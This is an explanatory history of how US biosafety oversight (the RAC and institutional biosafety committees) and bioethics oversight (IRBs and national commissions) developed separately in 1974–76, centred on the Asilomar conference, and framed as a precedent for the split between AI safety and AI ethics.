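# How biology's safety and ethics oversight became separate, and what that implies for AI

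## What are biosafety committees and bioethics commissions, and where did each begin?

In the United States, separate bodies deal with the physical dangers of biological research and with its morality. Biosafety committees review laboratory work that could infect people or release a harmful organism. Bioethics commissions study moral questions in medicine and biology and advise the government on them. Most of this system dates from 1974 to 1976, when scientists, officials and members of Congress built the two sides under the same federal department but with little reference to each other. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has since divided in a similar way, so biology has the longer record of how such a division works out. The AI safety community focuses mainly on loss of control and catastrophic harm, while the AI ethics community focuses on fairness, rights and the harms that people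 suffer now.

Suppose a physician wants to treat an inherited disease by injecting a patient with a virus that carries a working copy of a gene and has been disabled so that it cannot multiply. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the physician's university asks whether the virus could start to multiply again, whether a nurse could catch it, and what containment the laboratory needs. An institutional review board (IRB) asks what the physician has told the patient, whether she agreed freely, and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk to her. A bioethics commission considers whether anyone should alter human genes at all. It is a national advisory body that publishes reports and does not approve or refuse individual experiments.

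The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) began with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources and putting the result into a living cell. Biosafety, the practices and containment that prevent accidental exposure to harmful biological material or its release, is an older and wider idea. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued rules for recombinant DNA work, the NIH Guidelines, and made them a condition of its funding. NIH also required each institution it funded to set up an IBC, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* describes as the first tier of review. The RAC, the panel that had drafted the Guidelines, was the national tier. NIH already had a model for the local committees in the institutional review board (IRB). Briggle points out in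 *Institutional Biosafety Committees* that Congress had formalised the IRB in 1974, and that it was also a local committee working under a federal mandate at the institution that did the research.

### Laboratory infections

Microbiologists have caught diseases from their own cultures since the field began. The 2026 review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* dates the first reported accident to 1893, when a researcher inoculated himself with the tetanus bacterium. By about 1900, published cases among laboratory staff included typhoid, cholera, glanders and brucellosis, according to a biosafety manual from National Academies Press. Robert Koch, who worked on anthrax, tuberculosis and cholera, began handling the bacteria inside a glazed box with oilcloth sleeves. The regulatory overview *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* traces the idea of containment to that box.

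Over 54 days in 1940, 15 of the 153 people who worked in one NIH laboratory building developed pneumonia from Q fever, a bacterial infection. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* describes this outbreak and reports a count by the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike of 104 laboratory cases of Q fever in the United States before 1951. *Effective methods for the inactivation of Francisella tularensis* cites Pike's later total of 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections of all kinds between 1930 and 1978, with 168 deaths. Infections in the surrounding community were rare.

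Much of the remedy came from the military. The US biological-warfare programme had its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Staff there worked every day with organisms chosen for their ability to infect, and they developed new safety practices through this work. From 1955 they shared these practices at annual conferences, at first only with other weapons laboratories and in the 1960s with health institutes as well. From 1969 laboratories could consult a federal booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which ranked disease-causing organisms by the danger they posed.

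Early biosafety was an engineering tradition. It protected laboratory employees with safety cabinets and rules about pipetting, and its experts were people who knew microbes. The risks were infections such as typhoid, and no one needed a philosopher to establish that these were harmful.

### Experiments on people

Research ethics began with harm that doctors had done knowingly. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published *Ethics and Clinical Research*, which described 22 studies by respectable investigators who had endangered their subjects, in most cases with no sign that the subjects had understood or agreed. The paper shocked the profession. The wider public was shocked when the New York Times exposed the Tuskegee study on 26 July 1972. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been following several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama. Its doctors did not tell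 the men what they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Research Act Protects Human Research Subjects* links the movement for formal protections to this and similar revelations. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on human experimentation in 1973, and the *National Research Act* became law on 12 July 1974.

About half of the statute deals with fellowships for young scientists. In the other half, Congress created an eleven-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its members were to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people, turn them into guidelines, and look closely at consent by children, prisoners and patients in mental institutions. Congress also told the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH,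 to require an IRB at every institution that applied for the department's health research money to study human subjects. Each board was meant "to protect the rights of the human subjects".

Congress gave the Commission a mandate that extended beyond consent forms. Section 203 called for a "comprehensive study of the ethical, social, and legal implications" of advances in biomedical research and technology, including projected ones. Senator Walter Mondale had proposed a national commission of roughly that breadth in 1968, soon after the first human heart transplant. Section 213 also barred the Secretary from conducting or funding research on a living human fetus until the Commission had made its recommendations on the subject, unless the research aimed to help that fetus survive.

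By then bioethics had institutes and a journal. The Hastings Center opened in New York State in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University began similar work around 1970 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Genetics was part of the discussion. The U.S. Congress's 1971–72 study *Genetic Engineering* reprinted scientific articles on gene therapy and genetic intervention beside an essay by the bioethicist Leon Kass on whether in vitro fertilisation amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn. Richard Roblin, one of the scientists reprinted there, would soon help write the most important document on the safety side.

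### An experiment that stopped for two reasons

Recombinant DNA became a concern of the safety tradition because of a planned experiment with a tumour virus. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in some animals. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join its DNA to a plasmid, a small piece of bacterial DNA that copies itself, and grow the product in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg because he feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg recalled to Discover that he "told him to go to hell", but on reflection could not be certain the experiment was safe. He suspended the work that winter.

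Pollack saw the problem quickly because he thought about infection. But many of the people who had taken up recombinant DNA were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Mertz gave up the project too, but largely because it might lead to the alteration of human beings, whereas her supervisor had stopped because the experiment might infect someone. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs her reasons from an interview she gave in 1977. As a student at MIT she had taken a class with the biologist Ethan Signer on the therapeutic, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Pollack's warning struck her as a hypothetical risk that she had not seriously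 considered, and it set her thinking about the larger subject. She said that at the time she thought "we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering", and that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit. She still took the hazard seriously. In 1972, after making the recombinant molecules by an easier method, she destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria.

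Safety and moral concerns stayed mixed for a while. In January 1973, two years before the famous Asilomar conference, Berg and others brought about 100 scientists to the same conference center in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. The subject was laboratory safety, but Yi quotes one participant, Francis Black of Yale, making a moral argument. Black said the lives that cancer research would save might justify the risk even if "five or ten people were to lose their lives". After Tuskegee, an obvious question was whether those people had agreed to the risk. Berg compared carelessness to playing Russian roulette with the welfare of people who relied on scientists' judgement. Afterwards he had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed, though none had fallen ill. Around the same time he was corresponding with Kass about the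 moral side of genetics.

### The two letters

The letters that followed the 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids warned about the hazards of joining DNA molecules but left out the social questions raised there. At the conference, a specialists' meeting held in New Hampshire that June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. The method was easy and would plainly work for other genes. Younger scientists raised broad social questions about it, and Yi notes that Maxine Singer of NIH, one of the two chairs, was keenly interested in such questions herself. But the majority voted to send a warning about danger. Singer and Söll (1973) wrote to Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, and to the head of its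 medical counterpart. They warned that some of the new hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They suggested a study committee "of appropriate individuals" and left the Academies to decide who was appropriate. The version *Science* printed that September was softer, saying that the molecules "may prove" hazardous.

Handler turned to Berg. Time's *Doomsday* described the Academy as having "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". In April 1974 Berg met at MIT with a small group of scientists who had been at Asilomar the year before, and they drafted an open letter. Eleven people signed it, including Boyer, Cohen and Roblin.

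Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published that letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution, but not a halt, in joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also called for an international meeting and asked the director of NIH to consider at once setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards, develop ways of keeping the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They admitted that these requests rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".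 Scientists everywhere observed the pause, which the National Library of Medicine calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The government established the RAC on 7 October 1974, 73 days after the letter appeared. Its charter repeated the request from Berg and his ten colleagues almost word for word, including the phrase "procedures which will minimize the spread of such molecules", and added no ethical task. NIH later described the committee's original job as writing rules for safe conduct, including biosafety practices and containment.

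### July to October 1974

The Act, the letter and the RAC all came within a span of 87 days. The letter was published exactly two years after The New York Times ran the Tuskegee story. As far as the documents show, that was a coincidence, and the two reforms had little in common besides their timing.

| | Research ethics | Recombinant DNA safety |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Exposure of the Tuskegee study in 1972 | Gene-joining experiments reported in 1973 |
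| State of the harm | Done and documented | Possible, with few data |
| Who seemed to be at risk | Research subjects, above all those in a poor position to refuse | Laboratory workers first, then the public |
| Who asked for action | Senators, after press reports | The scientists doing the experiments |
| Who could grant it | Congress and the President | The director of NIH, with a charter from his department |

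The government's own health service had committed the abuses in the Tuskegee case, so senators were reluctant to let it decide the remedy. Berg's group trusted that same service, which included NIH, and asked it to supervise them. This was also a much quicker route. NIH had already begun to handle such questions. Peterson reports that in November 1972 Andrew Lewis, a scientist at one of its institutes, asked his director what to do about colleagues who wanted samples of a hybrid virus he thought dangerous. Peterson also reports that Lewis's superiors agreed he should limit who received it.

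Each side also began with a moratorium. Congress suspended fetal research by law until a commission had said what was acceptable. The scientists agreed to suspend their own experiments until someone had measured the danger or found a way to contain it. Philosophers and lawyers could help decide what was acceptable, but it is less obvious what they would have contributed to measuring or containing the danger, at least as Berg's group had stated the problem.

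### A choice or a by-product?

Neither the Act nor the two letters records a decision to keep safety and ethics separate. The Act has no provision on laboratory hazards, and Berg and colleagues did not mention consent, eugenics or the National Commission. Both bodies advised the same Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, so rivalry between departments did not cause the separation.

The question more likely narrowed through a series of ordinary choices about whom to ask, without anyone having to argue that the ethics did not matter. A conference of specialists voted for the concern that most of them shared. The Academy passed the matter to a leading scientist in the field, who called in colleagues who knew about tumour viruses. They wrote to the agency that paid for much of their research, and the government adopted their wording.

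Timing also played a part. The ethics Commission existed in law two weeks before Berg's letter appeared, and Section 203 was broad enough to let it consider genetic engineering. But its members did not take office until December 1974, when the RAC was already two months old, and Congress had given them four months to deal with fetal research.

The division also arose partly because the problems differed. An IRB protects particular people, who can refuse to take part in a study. Researchers working with recombinant DNA could not ask permission of everyone who might one day carry an escaped bacterium, so they could not easily adopt the practices of research ethics, but they could readily use containment. This difference is a good reason for a separate procedure, but it does not answer the moral question in Black's remark about who may accept a risk on behalf of other people.

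The scientists do seem to have wanted to take the lead themselves. Peterson describes a split in the profession at the time. Radicals, in groups such as Science for the People, wanted the public to have much more say in which research went ahead. Reformists agreed that the issues needed open discussion, but thought that scientists should propose the policies because they had the expertise to weigh risks against benefits. Berg's group did what the reformists recommended, and their expertise mattered most on questions of hazard. Berg, Singer and Roblin all knew the moral debate well, but they did not explain in their letters why they wrote about hazards instead. Historians who accuse the scientists of shutting ethics out, several of whom Yi cites, rely mainly on the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where the organisers did deliberately set moral questions aside.

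## Why did the Asilomar conference keep to laboratory safety?

The meeting that Berg and his co-signers had asked for took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where he had gathered the tumour-virus researchers in 1973. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, and what precautions to take if they did. The organisers deliberately kept weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the programme. When participants objected on the last day that there was no statement on weapons, the organisers replied that opinion at the meeting was split. At least one organiser also believed on principle that scientists should direct their own research.

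### Berg's guest list

Berg ran the conference with David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, and two people who had worked on the earlier letters, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited people picked by the session chairmen, people who were using recombinant DNA or thinking of doing so, and experts who could help to assess the hazards. They wrote that they kept the numbers down to get a frank and searching analysis of the risks. They counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Excluding the journalists leaves 134, slightly fewer than the "over 140" biologists in the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation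 of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later in 1975 and had to turn the results into policy, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that others suggested names but the final list was Berg's.

Everyone at Asilomar seems to have been a scientist or science administrator, except for the press and four lawyers. Two of the lawyers, Daniel Singer (Maxine Singer's husband) and Harold Green, held positions at the Hastings Center, so the organisers knew where to find bioethicists, but they did not invite a philosopher. A few of the scientists worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric.

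The guest list was narrow even for a meeting about safety. Berg had mostly invited people who knew how to make recombinant molecules, and far fewer who knew how diseases spread. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought the meeting lacked ecologists.

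The radical group Science for the People sent an open letter instead of a delegate. The letter's signers included Ethan Signer, who had taught Janet Mertz about the uses of gene manipulation. They asked the participants to continue the moratorium until there were ways for the public to take part, and said molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter. Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away. Berg had invited one of the signers, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who did not come. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that another signer, Jonathan King of MIT, thought it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-wing guest among 150 people.

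### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference on Monday morning by excluding biological warfare from the discussion. He called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" and said that he and many others had long cared about the issue, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". Cobb takes these words from the historian Susan Wright, who worked from the conference tapes. The organisers also excluded the genetic engineering of human beings, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study of the meeting as a precedent for work on AI risk.

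Baltimore told the participants to put the hazards ahead of both the benefits and the molecular biology. He warned them that if they could not reach a consensus, they had no one else to turn to. Yet the National Commission, which had a broad mandate on biomedical research, had taken office less than three months earlier.

Commercial use was also missing, though no one seems to have announced its exclusion. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA in November 1974, four months after the call for a moratorium, and Yi shows that Berg knew about the effort. Some of the people assessing the hazards worked for institutions that stood to profit from the method. This was relevant to safety, since people with money at stake may judge a risk differently. Stanford later argued that a patent would help it make users follow safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence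 for this and points to the race to clone the insulin gene, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules.

The last of the programme's five subjects was "ethical and legal concerns", but the lawyers' session on Wednesday evening was largely about regulation and lawsuits. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public, through government, would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this frightened the scientists and made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement for the others to vote on.

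Berg may have had an earlier experience in mind. In the summer of 1971 he described his planned tumour-virus experiment at a summer school in Sicily, and about 80 people stayed up until midnight arguing over whether anyone should do such things. Many of the young Europeans were thinking of Hitler and behaviour control. Cobb quotes the journalist John Lear, who wrote that Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but "couldn't get a word in edgewise". Cobb also found two factual mistakes in the same passage by Lear, so the story may not be fully reliable.

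Baltimore had reasons besides keeping order at the meeting. In *Limiting science* (1978) he defended what he called the traditional pact between society and its scientists, in which scientists are responsible for choosing the direction of their work. He thought basic science needed protection from lay critics who wanted to steer biologists away from subjects such as genetics and aging. For someone who held that view, a moral debate about which research should exist was a threat in itself, unlike a debate about how to do research safely.

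### Matching the hazard to the containment

The organisers published the results in June 1975 as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its two principles were that researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. In practice, a scientist would estimate the risk based on the DNA's source and what it might do in its new host, then look up the precautions for that level of risk.

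| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Laboratory precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be slight | No eating or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but unlikely to cause more disease or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth; entry for staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones became available |
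| Moderate | Some probability of an organism that could cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside | Only ones with an appreciably reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested ones whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

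The last column was the new idea. A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA into a host cell. If the host was a bacterium too weak to survive in a gut or a sewer, and the vector could grow only in that bacterium, an escape would probably do no harm. Others had already thought of this, but Brenner took it up enthusiastically in a session on Tuesday afternoon. By the next morning, a group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, had drawn up a design for a safer vector. The organisers expected weakened organisms to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude".

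Mertz's abandoned plan to put DNA from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli* shows how the scheme worked. The experiment now came under the rules for animal viruses, which allowed it in a moderate-risk laboratory if the host and vector had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. A scientist who purified a piece of the viral DNA and showed that it did not turn cells cancerous could use an ordinary vector there, or a safer vector in a low-risk laboratory. Scientists who had disagreed about whether anyone should do the experiment could now argue about something they could measure, how well a strain of *E. coli* survived. But no level of containment addressed Mertz's own worry about altering human beings.

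The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They assigned DNA from mammals, especially primates, to the moderate level because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, but they had no figure for that likelihood. The expert panels had also reached very different conclusions. The plasmid panel brought a long, restrictive report. The animal-virus panel, which had misunderstood the schedule, wrote its two-page report on the night it arrived and put most experiments at moderate risk. The second page was a dissent by one member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, who wanted no one to join animal-virus DNA to other DNA until safe vectors existed. By the next day the panel had moved some way towards his position.

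One part of the statement, which came close to research ethics, required the chief investigator to tell laboratory staff about the possible hazards before an experiment began. The organisers also recommended regular health checks for them. Containment was meant to protect people outside the laboratory, but no one had to inform them of the hazards. James Watson had raised this difficulty at the 1973 meeting. Replying to Francis Black's remark about five or ten deaths, he said the dead could easily be people who had no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame of finding the cause of cancer.

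### From a ban to a postponement

Weapons still came up at the conference, despite the organisers' efforts to keep them out of the discussion. Richard Novick, a New York microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons, chaired the plasmid panel. Its members wrote that military uses had "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" and asked for an international treaty against making altered microbes for any military purpose. They wanted the whole conference to endorse this, but the organisers left it out of the statement they drafted on Wednesday night.

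When someone asked on Thursday morning why the conference was keeping to laboratory safety, Baltimore replied that it was "a conscious decision, based on the demonstrable split in opinion". He said some participants had told the organisers at length that forbidding experiments was "a philosophical question of rights of free inquiry". According to Wright's account of the tapes, others repeatedly tried to add that certain experiments were too dangerous to perform under any circumstances, but Berg and Baltimore resisted them.

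Berg then offered a compromise, suggesting that some experiments "should not be done at all" with any containment then available. Only a few people voted against it. In the published statement, this became a list of experiments to defer until containment improved: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful. The list restricted materials and quantities but did not mention weapons, although Novick's panel had objected to the purpose of the work.

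Baltimore had treated the belief in free inquiry as a reason for the meeting to avoid philosophy, but that belief was also a philosophical position, and the people who held it got what they wanted.

Berg had to finish by noon, so the rest of the final session was hurried. Brenner asked for a vote on whether "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards", and nearly everyone agreed. Participants argued over particular levels of containment until the lunch bell, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his panel's report. Berg called for a show of hands on the statement as a whole, while Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The RAC met for the first time the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules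 for federally supported laboratories.

### Did agreement depend on the narrow agenda?

Capron gave the best-known version of this claim in *The Lessons of Asilomar for Today's Science*, published in The New York Times's Room for Debate series in May 2015. Many readers know it from the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). In 2000, Capron had brought many of the conference's leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists, social scientists and officials. By his account, their consensus was that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited the questions to safety. Berg took a similar view in *Nature* in 2008, predicting that an Asilomar-style meeting on issues full of ethical and religious conflict would end in acrimony.

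Writing about the editing of human embryos, Capron concluded that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle such questions. He thought Asilomar worked because its agenda was narrow, and that for the same reason scientists should not copy it when the disagreement is moral.

LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, defended the conference on other grounds in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He wrote that "one can quibble about" the short invitation list and the semi-private setting. He thought it more important that caution made sense, because no one in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that scientists earned public confidence by raising the alarm before anyone was hurt. He did not argue that agreement had required a narrow agenda.

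The claim is convincing for human genetic engineering. The participants could barely agree on containment in three and a half days, and the evening in Sicily suggests how a discussion of eugenics might have gone. They also had some reason to deal with bacteria first, because researchers were ready to clone genes in *E. coli* at once and no one yet had a practical way to genetically engineer a person.

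This explanation is less convincing for weapons, since the participants raised that subject themselves and almost all accepted Berg's softened wording. The panel that had asked for a ban included Cohen, who disliked restrictions. Governments had already largely settled the principle. They had negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into effect on 26 March 1975, four weeks after the conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised the conference and nation states the convention. One could argue from this that Baltimore was right to leave weapons to diplomats.

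Baltimore, though, does not seem to have known what the diplomats had agreed. At a meeting shortly after Asilomar, he said that an international treaty would be a good idea, and an official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then called to tell him that the 1972 convention already covered new biological weapons. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson of Harvard could have explained the threat at the conference. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme, one of a class of enzymes used to cut DNA for joining, and had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up the American weapons programme. Cobb finds no sign in Berg's or Meselson's papers that Berg considered inviting him. A declaration would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union, which had secretly begun to apply recombinant DNA to weapons before the conference met, but it would at least have recorded that biologists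 opposed such work.

### Who decided which questions counted?

Critics of the conference have made two easily confused complaints, one about its subject and the other about its authority. Senator Edward Kennedy made the second in a speech at Harvard in May 1975. He praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but said that the matter went beyond their technical competence and that they had made public policy in private. Calling the process private was a little unfair, because reporters sat through every session and published as soon as the conference ended. But their readers could only learn what the scientists had decided. Adding a day on ethics would not have met Kennedy's objection, since the same people would still have made the decisions.

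Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, objected to the conference's subject. He attended and, according to Fredrickson, was among the more cautious participants. Later in 1975 he asked publicly whether human beings wanted to take responsibility for designing new forms of life, and he worried about moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms, which evolution had long kept apart. Some of these concerns were about safety, but the containment scheme could not handle them because it dealt with one experiment at a time, and he was asking about the effects of thousands of experiments over many years.

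The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky made both complaints in his 1982 history of the controversy. As Fredrickson summarises it, he criticised how the organisers chose participants, set the limits of discussion and controlled dissent. He suggested they could have asked health bodies for nominations and sought help from environmental groups and organisations concerned with safety at work. Most of these suggestions would have brought in more kinds of safety expert, and they would have met Anderson's objection as well as anyone's. Krimsky also conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open. The reunion in 2000 reached a similar conclusion, though Krimsky thought the organisers had given up too much to keep control.

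In *Taking responsibility*, written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the real legacy of Asilomar is its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists take charge of the risks and expect public trust in return. He believes this wins scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run but has bred distrust over time. He had made a related argument with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that Asilomar had dominated scientists' ideas of how to handle gene editing. Baltimore still offered the meeting as a model. In *Asilomar*, his slides for a talk (Baltimore, 2017), he calls it a "landmark in social responsibility" and asks what can be learned from it about handling future events in biomedical science.

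Walters and Hurlbut disagree about trust, but neither account fits the first years after the conference well. Walters thought the scientists' candour had raised public confidence, and Hurlbut describes short-run acquiescence, but Fredrickson reports half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety", with angry hearings, town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. People calmed down later, once they had public rules to argue over. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, another anniversary study, finds that local regulation in the Boston area made it possible for the biotechnology industry to operate there. If he is right, a wider and less polite argument outside the profession achieved some of what the conference had tried to achieve alone.

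The organisers could control what participants discussed, but not how the public understood recombinant DNA. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how people saw it in terms of the 1960s debate on remaking humanity. In 1975 The New York Times linked the research to altering human beings, whether to prevent disease or to create "armies of obedient slaves". Laboratory safety rules did not address concerns about such uses.

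The critics' case looks strongest in light of the organisers' recommendations for the future. They asked for annual workshops, training courses, and research on how well bacteria survive outside the laboratory, but did not ask anyone to take up the subjects they had excluded. They could have recommended that another body consider eugenics and patents without the participants having to agree about either. The new national commission was an obvious candidate. French officials had responded to the Berg letter in 1974 by setting up one committee for the safety limits and another for the ethical problems. They put leading molecular biologists such as Jacques Monod and François Jacob on the ethics committee.

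## Who sat on each body, and what could it compel?

The RAC could not enforce the interim rules it adopted after Asilomar. It advised the director of NIH, who could withhold money from scientists who broke the rules. Congress created the National Commission in 1974, and later its successor, the President's Commission, to study ethics, but neither could stop an experiment. Only the local committees could refuse permission for a particular project, and federal rules gave them that power. The table compares these bodies in their early years, when NIH belonged to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW).

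| | RAC | IBC | IRB | National Commission | President's Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | HEW charter | NIH Guidelines | National Research Act and HEW regulations | National Research Act | 1978 act of Congress |
| Members | 15 to 40 at different times | At least 5 | At least 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Outside members | Few until late 1978, when 6 non-biologists joined | At least 2 with no tie to the institution | At least 1 with no tie to the institution, and 1 non-scientist | 6 who had not done research on human subjects | 5 from fields such as law, ethics and social science |
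| Staff | NIH's Office of Recombinant DNA Activities | The institution's | The institution's | Its own | Its own |
| Power to stop work | Only through the NIH director | Could refuse projects at its institution | Could refuse projects at its institution | None | None |
| Lifespan | From October 1974, no fixed end | From 1976, permanent | Required by law from 1974, permanent | 1974 to 1978 | January 1980 to March 1983 |

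### The RAC's first members and its lay chairman

Hans Stetten chaired the RAC in 1975. The National Library of Medicine's profile of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, names Fredrickson as the first chairman, but his own account contradicts this. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes how the committee finished its draft rules at La Jolla, California, in December 1975. Stetten telephoned Fredrickson with the news, then told the members that the director wanted a public hearing.

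The hearing took place in February 1976 before a different panel, the Director's Advisory Committee, which included people from law, ethics and consumer affairs. The RAC was still mainly scientific, and NIH relied on this panel for other points of view. Fredrickson remembered best the advice of Judge Bazelon, who told him to air everything because "if the public doesn't accept it, it just isn't worth a God-dam". NIH then changed the draft a little, mostly by adding administrative structure.

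Fredrickson's own regret about the early membership was that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not brought in scientists from other disciplines, above all experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* would start an epidemic. Ephraim Anderson had exposed the same gap at Asilomar with his show of hands.

The larger change came in 1978, when Joseph Califano, the Secretary of HEW, asked for lay members and a lay chairman. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that his department added 14 people to the RAC on 29 December, six of them non-biologists. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman. Califano also took the power to appoint members away from the NIH director. Fredrickson worried that lay members would not fully understand the technology, but the National Library of Medicine reports that he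 came to support the change after seeing it ease political tension under Thornton.

Califano had widened the committee, but more than half of the new members were still biologists. By 1995 it had 24 members, including lawyers, ethicists and political scientists. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) lists LeRoy Walters, the Georgetown bioethicist, as chairman. Alexander Capron, who had lectured the scientists on law at Asilomar, was also a member.

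The rules for institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) were looser. An IBC needs at least five members, two of whom must have no tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A university could therefore fill three of the five seats with its own people. The national commissions had no such built-in majority for the researchers' side.

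Fredrickson writes that the scientists had rejected nearly all suggestions of control by their own institutions, because they did not want colleagues second-guessing their experiments and felt more comfortable with NIH. They then found it irksome to wait for NIH to approve every change to a project. The 1978 revision began to return responsibility to the institutions and required each one to appoint a biological safety officer. In 1981 a RAC working group suggested removing the detailed rules on who should sit on an IBC, but the minimum of five members and two outsiders survived. *Institutional Biosafety Committees* still gives it as the requirement more than 20 years later.

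### Researchers in the minority

In the National Research Act, the U.S. Congress required that five of the National Commission's eleven members, "and not more than five", be people who had done research on human subjects. That left the researchers one vote short of a majority. The Secretary filled the other six places with three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women, whom the Institute of Medicine counts as a social worker. The members could choose their own chairman, and the post went to Kenneth Ryan, a physician at the Boston Hospital for Women.

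The U.S. *Public Health Service Act* required the President to appoint eleven members to the President's Commission: three distinguished researchers, three people distinguished in medical practice or health care, and five people from other fields such as ethics, theology, law and the social sciences. People from medicine and biomedical research could therefore hold six of the seats. Full-time federal employees could not serve.

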